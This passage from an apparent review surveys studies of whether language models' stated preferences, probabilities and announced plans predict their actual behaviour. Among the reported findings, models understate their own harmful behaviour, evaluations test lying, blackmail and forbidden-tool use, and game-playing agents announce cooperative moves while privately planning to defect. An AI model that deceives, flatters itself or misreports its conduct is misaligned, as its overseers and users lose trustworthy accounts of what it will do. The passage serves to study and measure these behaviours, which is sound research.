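| neutral answers allowed | forced choice | markedly higher |
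| neutral answers allowed | neutral answers allowed | near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers in the first stage raised the agreement from about 0.2 to about 0.7. A forced answer counts the same whether the model strongly favours one value or has no view and just picks one. When neutral answers are allowed, only the firmer preferences go into the ranking, and these predict the decisions better. But every model gave neutral answers to at least 48% of the comparisons, so the better predictions come from about half of the comparisons at most, and the rest have no stated preference to check.

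The agreement disappeared when the models could also be neutral in the dilemmas, mainly because some of them almost always gave neutral answers. If a model is neutral in 95% of the dilemmas, only 150 decisions remain for ranking 16 values. Agreement near zero then shows that the ranking from the dilemmas is unreliable, not that the model acts against its stated values.

Which version better predicts an agent's behaviour depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If it must book a courier by noon, it has to pick one even if it finds them equally good, as in the forced dilemmas. If it can wait or ask its owner, doing so corresponds to answering "it depends", and the researcher should count it as a decision in its own right.

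Neutral answers matter even more for ambiguous options. An undecided agent of Bewley's kind can't rank a bet on red, which has a known 1/3 chance of winning, against a bet on black, whose chance is between 1/6 and 1/2, so "it depends" is an accurate answer. Leaving out neutral answers would remove the comparisons that ambiguity affects and make the agent's stated preferences look like better predictors than they are.

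Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of the values into its instructions before it decided the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the decisions closer to the ranking, and in the Claude models it moved them further away. So an agent's decisions may not follow its stated preferences even when its instructions include them.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues gave models choices that they had to act on. In each trial a model read two tasks, named one of them on the first line of its reply, and then did it. Twenty models took part in three experiments:

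- 900 choices between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius
- 900 choices between two questions to answer, most of them taken from the website Quora
- 720 choices between two pieces of professional work from different sectors, such as manufacturing and real estate

In the third experiment, the researchers cut off each reply after 300 tokens to save money. The models had no information about this limit, so they chose as though they would have to do the whole job.

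The models generally picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, even when both tasks required the same amount of text. They also tended to avoid questions when the asker would not want to hear the honest answer. Wang and colleagues point out that developers probably did not intend these preferences, since they train models to do tedious work and answer honestly.

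Several models also had a strong bias towards either the first task or the second. Wang and colleagues called this bias strong if it would make a model pick the task in the favoured position 76% of the time when both tasks were equally attractive. Suppose such a model would pick one task 76% of the time if position had no effect. It will pick that task 91% of the time in the favoured position, but only 50% of the time in the other. The researchers randomised the order and estimated the bias separately, so it should not distort the average preferences they report. But it does affect individual choices, and a real agent usually sees its options in only one order.

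The bias also affects the evidence that preferences are coherent. Wang and colleagues measured how often a model's choices among three options form a cycle. For the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67), and excluding models with a strong position bias weakened the correlation to −0.60. For professional work, the same exclusion weakened it to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. But the cause matters for predicting what an agent will do, because a choice that follows the order of the options is easy to predict from that order, but not from any question about the tasks.

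These choices have consequences in at least one clear sense, because they determine what the model does next. Predicting what the agent will do doesn't require knowing whether doing 40 conversions matters to a model as it would to a person. But the three experiments do not show whether stated preferences would have predicted the choices, because they have no hypothetical version for comparison. Researchers could easily add one by giving fresh copies of the model the same pairs and asking only which task it would prefer.

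The tasks also involved no ambiguity, since the model could read in advance what it would have to do. An experimenter could add ambiguity by repeating the two-colour urn test with work as the stake, so that the ball drawn decides whether the model has to convert 10 temperatures or 80. Making the shorter task slightly shorter for the unknown urn would break ties. A model that dislikes tedious work but still picks the known urn for both colours in most runs would be taking on more actual work to avoid unknown odds.

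### Rankings used as incentives

If a model's preference for an outcome is real, the model should be willing to work for that outcome. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first asked each model to choose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving the lives of different numbers of people from different countries, or adopting different public policies. They then fitted a ranking of the outcomes to some of these choices. The ranking correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices they had not used to fit it, so by the usual standard the models had coherent preferences.

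The models then entered a fictional competition. They wrote essays, reports on technical failures and summaries of grant proposals, and translated texts from Chinese. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to pay for a particular outcome if the model's piece won. In one version this outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models that were not shown the sponsor's promise then judged which piece was better.

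For comparison, Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt. If a change made no difference, the judges should prefer the resulting piece half the time.

| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| an outcome the model ranked high instead of one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| an added plea for effort | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" instead of "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
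| a harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the models' rankings had no clear effect on the quality of their work. A larger gap between the two outcomes in the ranking did not produce a clear effect either. The models could have done better, because the plea for effort improved the same kinds of work. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays also made no difference.

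The models may have treated the sponsor as part of a story, but they did not ignore such promises altogether, since their work got worse when the same story promised a harmful outcome. Training may have taught them to hold back when a request mentions something harmful, but not to try harder for something good. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the rankings describe how models answer comparison questions and are not evidence of desires that motivate them elsewhere.

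The incentive was also ambiguous, which the experiment did not control for. The prompt offered the outcome only if the piece won, and the model had no information about how good the other entries were or how much extra effort would improve its chances. An agent that values options by their worst case might assume that effort would make no difference, and so ignore even a prize it valued highly. This would not explain why a plea for effort worked so well, unless the models followed it as an instruction. Telling the model that good work raises its chance of winning from 20% to 60% would show whether the unknown odds weakened the incentive.

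Other results are more favourable to stated preferences. Zhou and Ackerman report that Katarina Slama and colleagues, in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but that effects on task performance were mixed or absent. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how long models persisted in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. This doesn't contradict Zhou and Ackerman, because a model can persist for longer without doing better work.

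Stated preferences therefore seem to predict a model's later choices between similar options better than they predict the quality of its work. A shop agent's stated preference might help predict which courier it books, but be of little use in predicting how carefully it checks the couriers' records first. When an option is ambiguous, the checking may matter as much as the choice, because the records could give the agent a better idea of the odds.

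### Stated probabilities and medical decisions

An agent's choice under uncertainty depends on what it wants and how likely it thinks each outcome is. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the probabilities models report explain their decisions. The models read about children with a fever, babies who would not stop crying, and patients who might have heart disease or diabetes. In one session, a model estimated the probability of a particular illness. In a separate session, it read the same facts and chose to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision.

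Yamin and colleagues reasoned that a reported probability should reflect all the model's information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of illness and diagnoses illness in 40 of them. If the reported probability is complete, those 40 should be ill no more often than the other 60. If 45% of the 40 are ill but only 20% of the 60 are, the model's diagnoses used information that its reported probability left out.

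Researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four sets of patients. In all 16 combinations, the decisions contained information about the illness that the reported probabilities did not. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting illness modestly for most of the models, by about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with more reasoning and 6% for GPT-5 with less reasoning, but by 15% for Llama.

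A model's decisions should also shift in a consistent direction as its reported probability rises. Only one of the 16 combinations clearly violated this condition, so the probabilities had a real but incomplete connection with the decisions. Even a model that satisfied both conditions might not hold the beliefs it reports, because the tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting.

The decisions were still hypothetical because they didn't affect any patient's treatment. But they had correct answers, so researchers could check a model's knowledge, which they can't do by asking which of two values matters more.

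In a second study of the same kinds of patients, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, inferred how the models weighed their possible mistakes. If *p* is the reported chance of illness, the expected costs are:

- (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm, for diagnosing illness
- *p* × the cost of a missed illness, for ruling it out
- a fixed cost, for deferring

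The researchers found the costs that best fitted each model's decisions, allowing for some randomness. They also asked each model directly how it weighed the costs. They then calculated how often each set of costs, combined with the reported probabilities, led to the decision the model had made.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, less reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
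| GPT-5, more reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |

The models' own accounts of their priorities thus predicted their decisions poorly. The comparison somewhat favours the inferred costs, because the researchers fitted them to the decisions. Some models also deferred in almost every case for some groups of patients, and any set of costs that assigns a low cost to deferring will match such decisions. But a model that could describe its own priorities well should have reported that low cost.

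### When a single probability is not enough

Both of these studies ask for one probability per patient, so they would misread an agent whose beliefs are a range. Suppose a missed illness costs 3, a false alarm costs 1 and deferring costs 0.8. The following table compares an agent that thinks the chance of illness is 30% with a maxmin agent that thinks it lies anywhere between 10% and 50%:

| Decision | Expected cost if the chance is 30% | Worst expected cost if it is 10% to 50% |
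|---|---|---|
| diagnose illness | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| rule it out | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| defer | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The first agent diagnoses illness and the second defers. If required to give a single number, the second agent may well report 30%, the middle of its range. A researcher who used this number would conclude that the agent's loss from deferring is less than 0.7, when it is actually 0.8. The researcher would mistake the agent's dislike of unknown odds for a preference for deferring.

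The test of whether reported probabilities are complete might not expose the mistake. Suppose the agent has a wide range of probabilities for some patients and a narrow one for others, but reports 30% for all of them. It will defer for the first group and diagnose the second. If both groups are ill equally often, its decisions add no information about the illness, so it passes the test. Yet the reported 30% doesn't explain why it treats the groups differently. Yamin and colleagues allow for agents that consider the worst case over several possible sets of utilities, but not over several possible probabilities.

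Matching probabilities would reveal the range, because the probabilities for "ill" and "not ill" would add up to less than 100%, and the shortfall would equal the width of the range. The same is true of the infra-Bayesian agent with its levers.

One result in the second study looks like ambiguity aversion. When the researchers added a probability to the prompt, the models became more decisive, and the inferred cost of deferring rose relative to that of a false alarm. This happened whether the number was the true probability or the model's own earlier estimate. An agent that deferred because the odds were unclear should become more decisive once it has a definite number.

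A simpler explanation is that models can calculate more easily when the prompt includes a number. When given the true probability, GPT-5 with more reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 made the decision implied by their inferred costs about 99% of the time. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could tell some models that the chance of illness is 30% and others that it is "between 10% and 50%". Both groups would have numbers to calculate with, but only the second would face ambiguity.

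The change matters for prediction whatever its cause. Yamin and colleagues calculated how much the models' decisions should improve with better probabilities if the costs stayed the same. These predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26) across models, patients and the measures used to judge the decisions. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers used the costs inferred from the new decisions. Preferences measured without explicit probabilities therefore did not predict how the models would use those probabilities. Similarly, an agent that plans from a report with exact odds may weigh its options differently when it later acts without those odds.

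Bets are another way to compare beliefs with actions. According to Yamin and colleagues, Pal and colleagues tested in 2025 whether models bet in the same direction as their stated beliefs. When an event is ambiguous, an agent may reasonably refuse to bet either way. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens costs 55 cents, and one that pays $1 if it doesn't costs 45 cents. A maxmin agent that thinks the chance is between 40% and 70% values the tickets at 40 cents and 30 cents, so it buys neither. Asked for a single probability, it may report the middle of its range, 55%, or something higher. A test that forces it to buy one of the tickets would not show that it prefers to buy neither.

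### From separate choices to games

In a game, a choice can affect what the agent can do later. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three open-weight models play against a scripted partner for up to five rounds. In each round, each player received 10 tokens and chose how many to use. They either contributed to a shared project, contributed to avoid a possible loss, or harvested a shared resource that could run out. Their choices also affected a score for the environment.

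The researchers assumed that the models valued the final result of a game by this formula, apart from a scaling factor:

U = θₘ[(1 − θₐ)*X* + θₐ*Y*] − θₑ|*X* − *Y*| + θᵥ*E*

Here *X* is the model's own earnings, *Y* is the partner's and *E* is the environmental score. θₘ is the weight on money, θₐ sets how that weight is divided between the model and its partner, θₑ is the weight on avoiding inequality and θᵥ is the weight on the environment. To vary these priorities, the researchers gave the models 24 descriptions of what to value, and also tested them without any such instructions.

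A model may contribute little because it puts little weight on its partner's interests or because it doesn't look ahead to later rounds. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the weights together with other features, including how far the model looks ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it acts at random. Separately, they estimated the weights from 15 sets of one-off choices, most of which economists had designed to measure people's concern for others or for the environment.

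The preferences estimated from the one-off choices did not consistently predict what the models did in the games. However, a description fitted to one game helped to predict choices in the other two, so the models' behaviour in the games had some consistency that the usual measurements did not capture.

This consistency may not come entirely from preferences. One-off choices can't show whether a model looks ahead or repeats its last move, because they have no earlier or later rounds. A description fitted to a game includes these habits, which may explain some of its success in the other games. Anyone who wants to predict an agent's behavior therefore has a practical reason to test it in a situation with the same structure as the real one, even if the content is different.

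Abels and colleagues told the models what rule the partner followed, so its behaviour was never ambiguous, whereas real agents often have to guess. Suppose two players must contribute 10 tokens between them to avoid losing everything, and an agent knows only that its partner will give between 2 and 8. An agent that plans for the worst case contributes 8, while one that relies on its best estimate of 5 contributes 5. Someone who assumed that the first agent also expected its partner to give 5 might attribute its extra three tokens to generosity or concern for the environment. Disclosing the partner's rule would show whether that was right, because a cautious agent would then contribute only what was needed, while a generous one might still give more.

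## Whether models can predict their own behaviour

A plan is often also a forecast. When a shop agent writes that it will try the new courier if the established one is full, its owner may rely on it to do so. A sophisticated agent also plans around its own forecast of what it will do later. In the two-stage urn with $100 on yellow, a maxmin agent values being bound to black at $33.33 times the chance that it would otherwise bet on red. An agent that switches to red in 80% of runs should therefore pay up to $26.67 to be bound, but it will pay no more than $3.33 if it wrongly expects to switch in only 10% of runs.

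Researchers have tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour by asking them about it and then checking what they do. Some tests concern a single answer, and others a general tendency.

### Training models to predict their own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models (trained them further) to answer questions about their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character of the output would be. They also trained a second model to predict the first from examples of its behaviour. If the first model's predictions relied only on information in those examples, the second model's should have been equally accurate. The first model's were more accurate, and when the researchers modified its behaviour, its predictions changed to match. They concluded that models have privileged access to facts about themselves, meaning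 information that an outside observer with the same data lacks. Their summary, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, limits the claim to simple tasks.

The two models may also differ in ways that make one hard for the other to imitate. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* and tested 21 open models without any extra training. For pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical, they measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability, and separately asked it which was better. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-twin, such as a model that differs only in its random starting values. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. The more similar two models were, the more closely one's answers matched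 the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing further. This doesn't refute a result about models given extra training, but it shows that when a model predicts itself better than a different model does, that is weak evidence of privileged access.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) repeated Binder's kind of training with four models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting properties of its individual answers rose from 46% to 74%, and Qwen3-30B's rose from 34% to 70%. But the training hardly helped the models predict how often they would do something across many situations. For Llama, the correlation between these predictions and its behaviour went from 0.18 to 0.19.

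Predicting one answer and knowing one's tendencies therefore seem to be separate abilities. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a model already has information about its next answer as it processes the prompt, so training only has to connect that information to the output. The rate at which it behaves a certain way across many situations is not present at any one moment. They have not tested this hypothesis.

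With ambiguous options, it matters whether a model can predict a single answer, such as what it will bet if it learns that the ball is not yellow, and whether it can predict a tendency, such as avoiding unknown odds. A sophisticated agent in the two-stage urn only needs to predict the single answer.

### Asking about AI agents in general

The main experiment in *Strangers to Themselves* concerns tendencies. It covers nine evaluations, which measure how often a model:

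- treats people differently by age, gender or race in decisions such as loans and parole
- uses a forbidden tool under pressure
- answers exam questions correctly
- abandons a correct answer when the user objects
- picks an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points
- breaks an airline's rules for an insistent customer
- passes such a customer to a human
- lies under pressure
- resorts to blackmail, leaks or letting someone die when its goals are under threat

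None of these is a choice under ambiguity, so the results bear on urn bets only by analogy.

The experiment had twelve model entries. Six were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with reasoning off and once with reasoning set to low.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the evaluation of whether models abandon correct answers, each condition is an exam subject, and the model predicts how often it will abandon them in that subject. Blandfort and Pawar calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across conditions. A model that predicted the same rate for every condition scored zero, since its predictions didn't show where the behaviour was more common.

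The measured rates contain noise. With 20 questions per subject, chance alone typically shifts the measured rate about 11 percentage points from a true rate of 50%, so even a perfect forecaster would not get a correlation of 1. The researchers therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect forecaster could expect. If half the variation in the measured rates is noise, the ceiling is √0.5, or about 0.71. They excluded any combination of model and evaluation with a ceiling below that value.

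| Source of the prediction | Information given | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| the model, about itself | a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| the model, about "capable AI agents in general" | a description of the situation | 0.16 |
| the model, about itself | its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | the same measured rates | 0.28 |
| the model, about itself | the exact test questions | 0.24 |
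| the model, about "capable AI agents in general" | the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| the other models, each about itself, averaged | the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| the other models' measured behaviour, averaged | no answers from any model | 0.53 |

Models predicted their own behaviour better when given the exact questions than when given a description, though the median result was still only 27% of the noise ceiling. The correlation of 0.24 is not clear evidence of even modest self-knowledge, because asking the same model about AI agents in general predicted its behaviour at least as well. The small difference between the two was within the margin of error.

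The 0.35 for other models' answers is partly due to averaging several answers, which cancels some of their individual errors. A fairer test compares one model's answers with each model's behaviour. On average, a model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with the other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models mostly describe AI assistants in general, probably based on what they learned from text about such assistants.

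A model can show self-knowledge only where its behaviour differs from that of other models. The model-specific share of the variation is roughly 1 − (*r*/*c*)², where *r* is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average of the others, and *c* is the noise ceiling. For exam accuracy this share was about 4%, because models do badly on the same subjects. For breaking the airline's rules it was about 97%, yet the models' forecasts correlated with their behaviour at only 0.11, even when they were given the exact opening of each task. They saw none of the conversation that followed, so they may have failed because long conversations are hard to forecast.

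The forecasts made with the exact questions added a little to what other models' behaviour already predicted, with an additional correlation of 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). Some of this gain may come from a better reading of the questions rather than from self-knowledge. The three frontier models did not describe themselves detectably better than the smaller ones, although the data can't rule out a small advantage.

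An experimenter could also ask a model what AI agents in general would choose when offered an ambiguous bet. Most of the small models that Tak and colleagues tested picked the known urn almost every time, so a model could forecast its own choice correctly just by assuming that AI agents are cautious. A model would show self-knowledge only if its answers about itself predicted its bets better than its answers about AI agents in general, and if models that bet differently gave different forecasts.

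### Flattering answers

The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that they predicted less harmful behaviour than they did for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, the rates they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they were given only a description and 9 points lower when they were given the exact questions. The models also predicted that they would use forbidden tools 42 points less often than they actually did. They predicted higher exam accuracy for themselves than for agents in general, so they were not simply choosing low numbers. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison with agents in general after seeing the final results, so it is weaker evidence than the tests they specified in advance.

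How models interpret the question may be part of the cause. In a separate comparison of wordings, 72% of answers were exactly zero when the question was about the model itself, compared with 49% when it was about a typical AI and otherwise unchanged. A model asked "would you?" often states a rule, such as "I would not", but when asked about AI agents in general, it estimates how often they do it. The question "what is your plan?" could cause similar confusion.

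Giving the models more detail about the test sometimes made their denials stronger. On average, one Gemini model predicted that it would pick the overvalued wrong answer 75% of the time, but its prediction fell to zero when the question spelled out the behaviour. The researchers also used a survey technique for embarrassing topics, in which the respondent says only how many items on a list apply, but it revealed no hidden self-knowledge.

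Self-flattery may affect a model's predictions less in Ellsberg's urn, where neither red nor black is an embarrassing bet, than in choices where one answer sounds responsible. For example, an agent may say that it will check a new courier's record before booking, because that is what a careful agent would do.

### Why training moves the target

As a possible remedy, Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on their own records, using questions about attitudes and behaviour. They measured each model's tendency to say yes by comparing how often it endorsed a behaviour when "yes" meant endorsing it with how often it did so when "no" meant endorsing it. They then trained each model to state how often it would answer yes to groups of such questions.

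On new categories of questions, the correlation between Qwen2.5-72B's predictions of this tendency and its behaviour rose from 0.76 to 0.85 after training. But the trained model's predictions correlated more strongly, at 0.95, with its behaviour before training. Training had changed how the model answered, and its predictions still partly described how it used to answer.

Suppose a model picks the known urn in 90% of runs, and researchers train it to say so. The training adjusts the same weights that produce its choices, so afterwards it might pick the known urn in only 70% of runs, making its trained answer wrong by 20 percentage points. Training it to say 70% may change its choices again, so researchers have to repeat the process until the forecast is right and further training no longer changes the behaviour. Gemma 4 31B came close after one round because its behaviour hardly changed.

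The trained self-knowledge was also narrow and did not consistently improve results on the other evaluations. Some of the apparent gains arose because training made a model's behaviour more typical, and so easier to predict from other models too. Anyone who trains an agent to forecast its choices therefore has to measure those choices again after training and repeat the comparison with other models.

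### Predicting a choice before reasoning

An agent may announce a plan quickly and reconsider it later with more time to think. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, come closest to testing a forecast of this kind. They used 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and asked models three questions in separate runs:

1. Reason step by step, then give the probability of taking each action.
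2. Without reasoning, give the probability of taking each action.
3. Without reasoning, predict the probabilities you would give after reasoning.

The second answer, which the researchers call the "gut" answer, is the baseline. If a model's decisions never changed when it reasoned, it could predict them perfectly by repeating its gut answer. A forecast shows that the model can do more than this only if the forecast is closer to the reasoned answer than the gut answer is.

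Naphade and colleagues measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the probability of each action after reasoning and *q* is its probability in the answer being compared. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. Suppose a model gives action A 80% after reasoning, 70% in its forecast and 40% in its gut answer. The divergence is about 0.03 for the forecast and 0.33 for the gut answer, so the forecast anticipated most of the change from the gut answer to the reasoned one.

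GPT-5.2's forecasts of its reasoned answers were on average much closer to those answers than its gut answers were. The researchers interpret this as the model having access to its later decision without working through the dilemma. But the forecast prompt mentions detailed reasoning, which may make the model consider the dilemma more carefully. Their examination of Qwen3-32B fits this explanation, since the forecast prompt spread the model's attention more widely over the text, which they suggest leads to a broader analysis. Asking the model what a capable AI agent would conclude after reasoning would help to separate better analysis from self-knowledge.

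Across the benchmark's four tasks, which also included predicting a later word in an answer, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. The objection about similar models applies here too. A model's own reaction to a question may also influence its prediction of another model's answer, which would make it look better at predicting itself by comparison. Blandfort and Pawar saw signs of this in their development data, although the self-prediction advantage in that data did not recur in the final test.

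The dilemmas were not ambiguous in the sense used here. Some involved a known 50% chance of failure, and others involved scarce resources or irreversible choices. The model also only wrote down a probability as its decision and took no action. To adapt the method to the two-stage urn, an experimenter could ask the model for a quick forecast of its bet after "not yellow", then let fresh copies reason and place the bet.

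### Consulting a fresh copy

A model can send a question to a fresh copy of itself instead of guessing what it would do. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) studied this with two older models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1. The models made 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with race and gender varied in the description. A fresh copy that wasn't told the person's race or gender gave the correct answer to "what would you have decided if you didn't know?"

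The numbers below show how far each model's answers were from those of the copy, measured by the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes":

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| the full description | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| an instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| an instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

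A difference of 1.34 changes the odds of "yes" by a factor of about 4, and one of 5.46 by a factor of about 235. Asking the models to imagine not knowing therefore took them much further from their real answers than giving no such instruction. Giving them a redacted description did not help either while the original remained in the conversation.

The researchers then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When asked to answer as if they didn't know the person's race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool 35% of the time and Qwen 8%. Their prompts were often faulty. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but left gendered pronouns in 18% of these calls. Sometimes a model omitted the question, as though the copy could see the earlier conversation.

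When Christian and Mazor supplied a copy's answer to a properly redacted prompt, both models mostly followed it, and their answers were closer to the blind ones than with the full description alone. In a second test, the models had to take sides in 60 disputes, and the copy did not know which party was the user. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's answer 79% of the time, and more often when that answer favoured the user (83%) than when it did not (76%). The researchers regard the difference as deliberate favouritism, but a preference for the user could influence the final answer without intent.

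To forecast a later bet, an agent usually has to imagine learning something rather than forgetting it. That may be easier, since the prompt can add that the ball is not yellow. But the failures show that a model can be badly wrong about how it would answer a slightly different prompt, even when it would take only one more call to find out.

### When rerunning can replace asking

An observer can use the same method without involving the agent, by running copies of it that start at the later decision. This works best when the observer can write that decision out exactly. The copies need the same text as the agent, including any plan, and the same model version, settings and tools. If the agent bets on red 80% of the time in the two-stage urn, the rate across 100 runs will typically be within about 4 percentage points of that.

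The copies must also have no more information than the agent will have, so the prompt must not reveal the mixture in the urn or the results of earlier runs.

Reruns are much less reliable when someone has to invent the situation. Blandfort and Pawar had a model write scenarios from descriptions of their evaluations, then ran the tested models on them. The resulting rates correlated with the real behaviour at only 0.14 on average, compared with 0.24 for asking models about the exact questions. Basing the scenarios on the exact questions did not help. The invented scenarios worked well only for blackmail and similar behaviour, where the correlation was 0.56. Using the exact material made those scenarios worse, because the model writing them copied the format of an email inbox but left out the pressure that had produced the harmful choices.

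When an agent has real tools, an observer can't rehearse a booking without making it. A simulated booking system avoids this, but the agent may recognise the simulation and behave differently. When nobody can reproduce the decision, Blandfort and Pawar recommend using the measured behaviour of a similar model or asking about AI agents in general. Relying on a similar model is risky for ambiguous bets if models differ as much in their attitudes to ambiguity as they did in breaking the airline's rules.

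Seeing the result of the reruns can also change what an agent does. If it learns that its copies bet on red, it can decide to bet on black, just as GPT-4.1 sometimes overrode its copy in the disputes. An observer can avoid this by keeping the result private. However, the reruns show only what the agent is likely to do, not which plan it prefers.

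## Whether agents carry out the plans they announce

Rerunning an agent can show what it is likely to do, but people who work with it often have only the plan it announces. If the agent departs from that plan, the departure may be sensible, a fault that a developer could repair, or the reversal that ambiguity aversion can cause.

### Four causes of a gap

Suppose the shop agent writes on Monday that it will try the new courier if the established one is full on Thursday. On Thursday the established courier is full, but the agent holds the parcel for a day instead. There are at least four possible causes:

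| Cause | What happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| new information | The new courier lost several parcels on Wednesday. | Rerun Thursday without that news. |
| inability or forgetting | The booking tool doesn't list the new courier, or Monday's plan is no longer in the agent's context. | Repair the tool or restore the text. |
| changed preference | Nothing unexpected happened, but the courier's missing record now counts for more. | Remove the other causes and see if the gap remains. |
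| insincere announcement | The agent never intended to use the new courier, and wrote what its owner wanted to read. | Ask for a private plan as well. |

New information here means something the plan didn't allow for, so "not yellow" in the two-stage urn doesn't count. Some gaps between plan and action arise by chance, and only repeated runs can show how many.

The two-stage urn test outlined earlier for language models can rule out most of these causes if the experimenter also asks for the plan in private and gives no other new information. None of the studies below compares known with unknown odds as that test does, but each can rule out some of them.

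### Private plans and public announcements

To identify insincere announcements, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, recorded a private plan as well as a public one. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent took three steps:

1. It wrote a private plan, which covered its intended action, its announcement and how it would react to the others' announcements.
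2. It announced an action to the group, after reading any earlier announcements.
3. It read all the announcements and chose its action.

The agents then saw what everyone had done and earned, and rated how far they trusted each other. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, and there were six games. Three of the games offer only two actions:

- In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. Ordering the expensive dish leaves a diner $3.80 better off whatever the others order, but everyone earns $3 if all order the cheap dish and only $2 if all order the expensive one.
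- In the El Farol Bar game, going to the bar pays $10 if at most two of the five go and loses $5 otherwise. Staying home pays nothing.
- In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a volunteer gets nothing. The others get $1 each if somebody volunteers, and everyone loses $5 if nobody does.

In the other three games, agents choose a number from 0 to 5, such as how many tokens to put into a shared pool.

When all five agents ran on the same model, they broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. Across all 18 combinations of model and game, about 79% of the broken announcements already differed from the agent's private plan. GPT-5.2, for example, typically planned to order the expensive dish, announced the cheap one and then ordered the expensive one. But most deviations were not in the private plan when GPT-5.2 played the El Farol and Volunteer's games, Claude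 played the Volunteer's game, and Llama played a fishing game.

An insincere announcement tells an observer little about whether the agent keeps its real plan. In the games with two actions, the published figures also show how often the final action differed from the private plan:

| Game | Model | Action differed from announcement | Action differed from private plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | 0.1% |
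| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% | 0.5% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| El Farol Bar | GPT-5.2 | 49.3% | 38.5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.6% | 31.6% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 98.6% | 0.0% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 29.2% | 46.3% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.9% | 35.6% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 65.7% | 9.5% |

On average, the agents' actions matched their private plans 82% of the time and their announcements 37% of the time. The agents almost always kept their private plans in the Diner's Dilemma, where the expensive dish pays more whatever the others announce. GPT-5.2 and Claude departed from their private plans far more often in the other two games, where the best action depends on what the others do. Learning the others' announcements would produce this pattern, since an agent that planned to volunteer has a good reason not to if two others have announced that they will. Such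 an agent may still have followed its plan, because the plan also covered how to react to the announcements, and the comparison uses only the single action the plan named.

Forgetting is an unlikely cause, because the final prompt repeated the agent's own plan and announcement. But this repetition may have led agents to copy the plan. Shi and colleagues also point out that the private plans the models wrote may not reflect how they reached their decisions. The experiment can't separate a changed preference from a reaction to the announcements. An experimenter could separate them by using scripted players and telling the agent, before it plans, what each player will announce.

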